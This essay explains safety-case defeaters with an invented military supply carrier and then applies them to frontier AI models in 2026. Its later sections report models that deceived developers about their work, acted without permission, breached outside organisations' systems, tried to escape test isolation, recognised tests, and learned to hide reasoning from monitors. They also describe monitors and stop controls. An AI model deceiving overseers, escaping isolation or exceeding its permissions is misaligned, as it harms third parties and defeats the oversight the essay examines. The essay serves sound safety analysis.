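Suppose the safety case for the carrier's supply route contains the claim that the camera software misses at most one crouching soldier in 1,000. A reviewer asks where the number comes from. A machine learning specialist finds that it is a score for single images, and she turns the question into the defeater that this score does not limit how often the software misses a soldier for a whole encounter. She checks 200 recordings of crouching soldiers and finds four in which the software never detected the soldier, which sustains the defeater. Since four in 200 is 20 times the claimed rate, the claim is almost certainly false as well.

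The team now assumes the worst case, that the software never detects a crouching soldier. The carrier then depends entirely on its proximity sensor to detect one, so the team adds a second sensor that works on a different principle. The team also confines the carrier to the fenced yard. The new claim is that in the yard, on dry ground and at up to 5 kilometres per hour, the carrier stops before it touches a crouching soldier, without relying on the camera software.

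For evidence, the team switches the camera software off and drives the carrier at crouching dummies 1,000 times without a contact. By the 3/r rule, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Marked paths keep encounters to five a year, and a soldier fails to get clear one time in 20, so the expected number of collisions is below

5 × 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00075

per year, or one in about 1,300 years. On the earlier risk matrix that is tolerable if ALARP.

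A doubt remains, because the team still can't say how often the camera software will fail in service. The mitigations have narrowed the claim so that the argument doesn't depend on this number, but the carrier no longer serves the supply route. Bloomfield and colleagues compare such partial answers with the existing practice of listing waivers, which are requirements that a system doesn't meet, each with a reason why overall safety doesn't suffer.

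The tests leave one doubt. The dummies wore dry uniforms, and a wet rain cape might reflect the sensors' signals poorly. The team argues that soldiers seldom wear wet capes on dry ground and that the carrier moves slowly enough for most people to step aside. The duty holder, who did not build the carrier, decides whether this argument is good enough. He accepts the doubt until October, on condition that the team tests capes by then, and the soldiers learn about the new limits in training. If the army later wants to use the carrier on the supply route again, the specialist's original defeater becomes active again.

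### Which doubts can stay?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of residual doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest a fourth, the contextual doubt, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The examples in this table are invented.

| Residual doubt | What is wrong | Example from the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The smaller claims suggest the larger one but don't guarantee it | The tests covered driving forwards, and the claim also covers reversing |
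| Evidential | Small weaknesses run through many pieces of evidence and may add up | One technician recorded every test by hand |
| Interior | A step is logically valid but does not hold where people use the system | The stopping distance assumes level ground, and the yard has a ramp |
| Contextual | Something outside the developer's control may change | Another unit starts to use the yard |

Labels like these help a team look for doubts it has overlooked, but they don't show which doubts are harmless. For example, a one-degree ramp may not matter, but a ten-degree ramp could.

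To accept a doubt, someone has to assess how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 seems to provide no method for this, and that some doubts may be impossible to assess by any method. For example, if the carrier's team can't list every hazard and relies on monitoring to catch the rest, then to accept a doubt about the monitoring it must estimate the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience in such cases. For the carrier, that means features that limit harm whatever the cause, such as a low speed and a soft bumper. A team can assess these features without knowing why the carrier might fail to stop.

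### Which doubt to tackle first

A large safety case may have hundreds of open defeaters. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them by four factors: how far each could lower the numerical confidence in the top claim, how badly it could damage the logic of the argument, how likely the team is to sustain it, and how much work it would take to resolve.

The specialist's doubt about the image score ranks high on all four. It was probably right, it undermined a central claim, and she could check it in a few days. If the team had first spent a month collecting more images to support the score, it would have wasted most of that month, because the revised case gives the camera software no credit.

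Relying on the fourth factor alone is risky, because a team that always takes the quickest doubt next can report 50 resolved in a fortnight while a doubt that could stop the project stays open. It would be sensible to set a date by which someone must start on each serious defeater, however much work it involves.

### Confidence in words or in numbers

Once the team has closed its defeaters, the duty holder may ask how confident the team is. In the pattern the 2021 templates give for answering, the team starts with a claim and an initial level of confidence, lists the reasons for doubt, and revises its confidence in light of them. The team must also justify how it combines the doubts with the initial confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a research topic. In many cases they expect a judgement in words, in which the team mitigates each doubt until it is no longer significant and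 the confidence remains "adequate".

The alternative is to give each part of the argument a probability and do arithmetic. There are two simple methods. The product method multiplies the probabilities, on the assumption that the parts are independent. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts each part's doubt from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

This gives a lower limit on confidence, however the parts are related. Barrett and colleagues tried both the product and the sum of doubts on a fragment of an argument with seven probabilities, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims that rested on evidence. The product was 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a value below zero, which they rounded up to zero. For confidence in the fragment to reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities would need to be about 99.3%.

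A full safety case is much larger. With 100 parts at 99.3% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives about 50%, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 30%. Confidence may also drop when the argument improves. If the carrier's team splits one loose step into three well-justified ones, it adds two more places for doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the figures upwards to compensate, but then the result depends on the adjustment.

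A more basic objection is that nobody has calibrated these probabilities. If an engineer is 99.3% sure of each of her claims, about seven in 1,000 should turn out to be wrong. By the 3/r rule, she would need about 430 checked claims, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that her error rate is that low. Few safety engineers can have such a record, because most claims in a safety case are never clearly confirmed or refuted.

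Barrett and colleagues offer a partial reply. They used language models in place of experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. On a set of forecasting questions that they selected, the method was better calibrated than the predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then used it to estimate the probability that a team would sustain each of eight defeaters. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable, but the estimates could still be consistently wrong. It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting questions, which resolve within months or years, transfers to doubts about an argument.

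A better reply is that the numbers can be useful without being accurate. Bloomfield and colleagues use them to find where the argument is weakest and to decide how much assurance a less critical system needs, not to pass or fail a case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats logical soundness and probability as separate perspectives on confidence. If the carrier's team assigns 0.99 to its brake tests and 0.7 to its records of how soldiers behave, it knows that the next observer should watch the soldiers, even if both figures are somewhat off.

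*Certus* (2025) describes a language for calculating confidence that is partway between words and numbers. It represents confidence as fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong partly to one grade and partly to another, so 0.75 might count mostly as "high" and partly as "medium". A defeater also has a degree of credibility, and lowers confidence in the claim above it. Before calculating anything, the software checks that the user's formulas follow 12 rules for handling defeaters. This check can catch a formula that treats a doubt wrongly, but not weak evidence that someone has graded "high".

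Words are more honest than numbers for most of the carrier's safety case. Numbers belong where the team has counted something, as with the 1,000 approaches to dummies. The team should then put the failure rate in the claim itself, where a reviewer can challenge the count, rather than add it to the finished argument as a grade.

### A card for the rain cape

Somebody will need to understand the verdict years later, whatever form it takes. Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Cards group 16 criteria under six questions. This invented example of a card covers the doubt that the duty holder accepted.

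| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Details | YARD-07, evidence validity, version 1, 3 September, status: residual |
| What? | The sensors may miss a soldier under a wet rain cape. This challenges the claim that the carrier stops in time. A soldier raised it at a review |
| Why? | All 1,000 approaches used dry dummies. If both sensors miss him, nothing else stops the carrier. Severe but unlikely |
| Who? | A safety engineer, a sensor specialist and a soldier from the yard. No automated tools |
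| When? | In operation, mainly after a shower |
| Where? | Both proximity sensors, anywhere in the yard |
| How? | Use on dry ground only, at up to 5 km/h. A cape can stay wet after the ground has dried, so some risk remains. Test capes by October, and review after any change of sensor |

Writing down the defeater exposes a weakness that is easy to miss in a meeting. The team chose two different sensors so that they would fail independently, but a wet cape might make both fail.

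Gohar and colleagues similarly found, when they filled in their own cards, that several defeaters in the literature were too general to act on and amounted to "unless it doesn't work". Answering the card's questions made people explain how the failure would happen. But a completed card can still be unclear. On their card for a drone that must avoid other aircraft, they describe delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, so a reader can't tell how long the delays were. They have published a dozen more cards from seven systems. These examples show that people can fill in a card, but not that using one helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

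### Does looking for defeaters make a system safer?

There is little direct evidence that searching for defeaters helps. A convincing study would give similar projects to teams that do and don't search for defeaters, then compare the hazards they find and the accidents that follow. Nobody appears to have done this, and accidents are rare enough that comparing them might take decades. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use of eliminative argumentation on real systems, but the people who write such reports have usually chosen the method themselves.

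The best example comes from Barrett and colleagues, who recount how external reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved in the review credited the reviewers' different mindset, because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The flaw was in the system and not just in its paperwork, so finding it surely mattered. But this is one case, and sceptical reviewers might have found the flaw without using the word "defeater".

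The main argument for the method is that people who write safety cases want a particular answer. An engineer who has spent three years on the carrier tends to notice tests that went well. Barrett and colleagues compare her to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of challenge, first within the team, then by colleagues who did not build the system, and finally by outsiders. The comparison holds only if the challengers have enough time and access. A reviewer who receives the carrier's safety case a week before deployment cannot effectively challenge the people who wrote it.

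Gohar and colleagues warn that unaddressed defeaters lead to unwarranted confidence and then to failures, citing the independent review into the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006. They also cite the review to warn that the search for defeaters can itself become a compliance exercise. A team could raise 60 doubts that it already knows how to answer, answer them all, and present the list as proof of rigour. Gohar and colleagues call the deliberate version of this "defeater hacking", which includes leaving out or misclassifying awkward doubts. They also note that people can manipulate numerical confidence to the same end.

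How much credit a team gets for answering a doubt affects this temptation. Under the 2024 rules, refuting a defeater only returns the claim to its earlier status. In the "i out of n" notation of Goodenough and colleagues, confidence grows as the team eliminates more doubts. Barrett and colleagues leave open how much credit to give. It seems right to give credit when the claim could easily have failed the test, as when the specialist watched 200 recordings, and none when everyone already knew the answer. A simple count of eliminated doubts treats both cases the same, so a team can get credit for answering easy doubts.

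Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, defeaters drawn automatically from logs and past failures, and third-party assessment. A duty holder can also ask how many defeaters the team sustained and what it changed as a result. If the team sustained none out of 60, the carrier may be unusually well designed, but it is more likely that nobody tried hard to prove the team wrong. The duty holder should then give the case to someone motivated to find faults, and delay deployment until that person has had time to examine it.

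## Do the same defeaters arise for general-purpose AI models?

A safety case depends on a stated use and environment. The carrier's duty holder knows what the carrier is for, where it will drive and who will be nearby. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about a general-purpose AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which one customer may use to write software and another to plan experiments, through tools that OpenAI has never seen.

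### A system without a stated use

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) says that engineers start by drawing a system boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for and defining the operational design domain, and that they usually consider only harm from intended use. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too narrow, while too wide a boundary makes the designer responsible for risks they can't control.

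For a model that acts through other software, it is hard to avoid drawing the system boundary too narrowly or too widely. A boundary around the model alone leaves out the damage the model could do with a customer's passwords, but including every customer's tools makes the developer responsible for software it knows nothing about. The developer also can't exclude misuse, which is one of the main harms people fear. Bloomfield and Rushby add that abilities such as natural language embed AI more deeply among people and institutions than designers may notice. They cite hazard analyses of a prescription monitoring system and a police face recognition system, both of which uncovered previously unrecognised social hazards.

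The carrier's designers chose its abilities, but the developer of a general-purpose model discovers many of the model's abilities by testing it after training, and some appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

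Safety cases for general-purpose AI models often start from one kind of harm instead of one use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an example whose top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A developer can support such a claim by arguing that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), or that the model could cause the harm but won't (trustworthiness).

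An inability argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next. The example divides its claim into two parts, that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Together these cover every attack, but the second part includes attacks that nobody has thought of, so the problem of completeness returns.

### The ten defeaters in a new setting

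Each of Adelard's ten defeaters has a counterpart for general-purpose models, although Bloomfield and colleagues did not write the list for them.

| Defeater | Form it takes for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| No feasible control | The skill that finds a security flaw for a defender also finds it for an attacker |
| Hazards vary with deployment | Every customer adds new tools, data and instructions |
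| Tolerable risk is lower or hard to assess | The worst harms have no accident record, and there is no agreed public limit |
| Involved personnel are hard to identify | A model with internet access can affect organisations that never dealt with its developer |
| Simulation tools are unreliable | The model may recognise a test, or affect real systems during one |
| Qualified staff are hard to find | The team needs both safety engineers and people who know large models well |
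| Causes are difficult to identify | Nobody can trace a harmful action to one part of the network or one training task |
| Likelihood is hard to quantify | A failure rate in tests doesn't give a failure rate in use |
| Completeness is difficult to justify | Nobody can list all the uses or all the abilities |
| Controls introduce new failures | Penalising a model for its written reasoning may teach it to leave things out |

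### Limiting a model, or not releasing it

In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two danger levels. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results) for two weeks. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence about its safeguards and the model's behaviour. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

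This is limited deployment by function and by user. The carrier's fence limits where it can go and works even if the camera fails. Limiting a function is harder because something has to identify the dangerous requests. A request to find the flaw in a program may read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

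Adelard's requirements template includes the option of not deploying a system, and here a developer chose that option. But keeping a model unreleased protects people less than keeping the carrier in its garage, because a model can do harm while its developer is training or testing it. In July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations were exposed to an unfinished product, and many may have had no part in its development.

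Limits on use therefore have to start with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Isolation had already failed again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

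A model that becomes better at finding security flaws may also become better at finding those in its own enclosure, whereas a fence doesn't get weaker when the army improves the carrier. A team that tested the enclosure with last year's model therefore needs to test it again with this year's. OpenAI does something like this by having its strongest models try to break out.

OpenAI also uses a form of safety monitor. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the activity. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20%.

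In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room itself fails, it denies every request (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This is a better recovery action than the carrier has, because a halted research job doesn't block a road. But under the August rules the decision to stop could take an hour, so stopping a few seconds faster makes little difference. Automatic pauses, which OpenAI proposed in September for urgent alerts, would help more.

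Controls can also cause new failures. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. If the grader in training also reads that reasoning and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, leaving the monitor without that evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against showing the reasoning to automated graders.

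### When a test is not a safe place or a fair one

A general-purpose model's test environment can cause harm as well as produce poor evidence, so it belongs in the hazard log. A fault in the carrier's simulator can hide a hazard but can't itself injure anyone. In July 2026, however, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes these incidents as breaches of real-world systems.

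A language model may also pick up signs that a task is artificial and behave differently than it would in real use. The carrier's camera software processes a simulated soldier and a real one in the same way, so the team only has to check whether the simulated images are similar enough to real ones.

The earlier formula for the weight of evidence shows how much this matters. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test with probability 0.99, and a badly behaved one that doesn't recognise the test passes with probability 0.4. A pass then has a weight of

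(0.99 − 0.4) / (0.99 + 0.4) ≈ 0.42.

If the badly behaved model recognises most tests and passes with probability 0.95, the weight falls to 0.02. These figures are invented, but a developer who can't estimate that probability doesn't know how much evidence a pass provides. More tests help only if the model doesn't recognise them. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

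Real test figures are just as hard to convert into a risk estimate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of test runs. If ordinary runs were independent and had the same rate, 200 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt. But the rate in ordinary use would be lower if testers had chosen tasks likely to provoke an attempt, and higher if the model had recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them. The 1.5% figure also doesn't measure how often an attempt would succeed.

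### Developers' own limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which could open new routes. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with High capability before deploying it, and must also do so during development if the capability is Critical.

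A team using the carrier's risk matrix needs both a severity and a likelihood. OpenAI's definition gives a severity, but "sufficiently minimize" does not specify a likelihood. Suppose a society would accept one expected death a year from a model. An accident that killed 5,000 people would then have to be no more likely than one in 5,000 a year. Nobody has agreed on such a figure, and the tests described above could not show that a model met it.

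OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly date from 2023. It said it was applying tougher safeguards than before. But a developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them, so outsiders have no fixed threshold to check the model against.

Public bodies have so far left much of this judgement to the companies. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This leaves the decision to the builder's own managers, whereas the carrier's duty holder did not build the carrier.

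InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, for common standards on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that society should set that limit, but leave open how anyone would enforce it.

They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI publishes. Like the carrier's image score, perplexity measures performance rather than danger, so it could at most trigger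 a closer examination.

### Who understands enough to decide?

Qualified staff matter as much here as they did for the carrier, and OpenAI has lost several. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* quotes the research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that demands on safety keep increasing because the company trains and releases models faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts that team as the third safety structure the company has taken apart. New staff need time to learn how such models fail, though the departures don't prove that too few people remain.

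The people who approve a model also need to understand the argument that it is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence now that decisions come faster and AI can write coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

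They propose that each decision-maker write a short safety case about their own understanding. This case must show that the person can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. It also includes a register of what the person doesn't grasp and whether that matters. A feeling of unease counts as a reason to look for a defeater, so a doubt can stay on record even when nobody can yet state it precisely.

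Barrett and colleagues tried this on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants to use an AI agent to write product code. RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, on which it could build its own, but model developers don't currently supply one. Neither can complete the argument alone, because RobotCorp knows its robots and the developer knows the model. The trial showed that people can write these documents, but it didn't test whether the documents reveal a poor understanding in a real decision-maker.

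People can also invalidate the argument by changing how they work, as the soldiers did when they began to step in front of the carrier. Suppose RobotCorp approves the agent for writing test scripts, and its engineers like the results and start using it to write the code that limits the force of a robot's arm. The safety case no longer covers how the agent is used, even though nobody has changed the model.

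### What developers now call a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and called the methods early-stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", saying that each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

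The guidelines cover training, not deployment. They include recorded dissent, a statement of residual risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi welcomes them but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of known problems.

By mid-November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI took only six weeks to turn safety cases from an aspiration into a requirement for these jobs, and some of the approved cases may be much less substantial than a nuclear regulator would expect.

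On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Each claim is specific enough to challenge, but they aren't independent. The second is weak if models recognise the tests. The third depends on the fourth, because a model that hid its reasoning could leave a record that shows no problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will publish its findings, and that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. He also argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge to give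 evaluators the same access as employees.

### Do the methods transfer?

Some researchers think established methods can work for general-purpose models if developers adapt them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the practice of safety-critical industries to approach safety cases for frontier models. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. But he also calls for new science, since current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release.

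The opposing argument is that these methods assume an understanding of the system that nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the methods into three strategies. Fault avoidance means building a system that doesn't go wrong, which requires a level of understanding they consider infeasible at present for machine learning. Fault tolerance means catching errors before they do harm, but a guard can recognise an error only if the requirements are well defined. For the carrier, an object inside the stopping distance is an error that a range finder can detect. No equally simple rule separates a harmful answer from a helpful one. Resilience means recovering after a failure, which doesn't help if the failure is irreversible.

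Long goes further, arguing that defining the boundary and intended use of a highly capable system raises unsolved scientific questions about what an agent is. Altman and Brockman accept part of the premise, saying that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a product than for the model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers faced a similar problem with commercial software of uncertain origin, and surrounded it with components they could verify. RobotCorp can likewise state what its robots do and limit their force with a separate mechanism, without trusting the agent that wrote the rest of the code.

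The model's developer has no such frame, because it has to argue about every use at once. It can still apply much of the engineers' practice, including outside challenge, recorded doubts and the power to stop. But it can't yet bound how often the model will fail. Bloomfield and Rushby put new methods of hazard analysis first in their research agenda. For systems too dangerous to be allowed to fail, they suggest early warnings and near-miss detection, so that people can impose controls before development or deployment reaches a critical stage.
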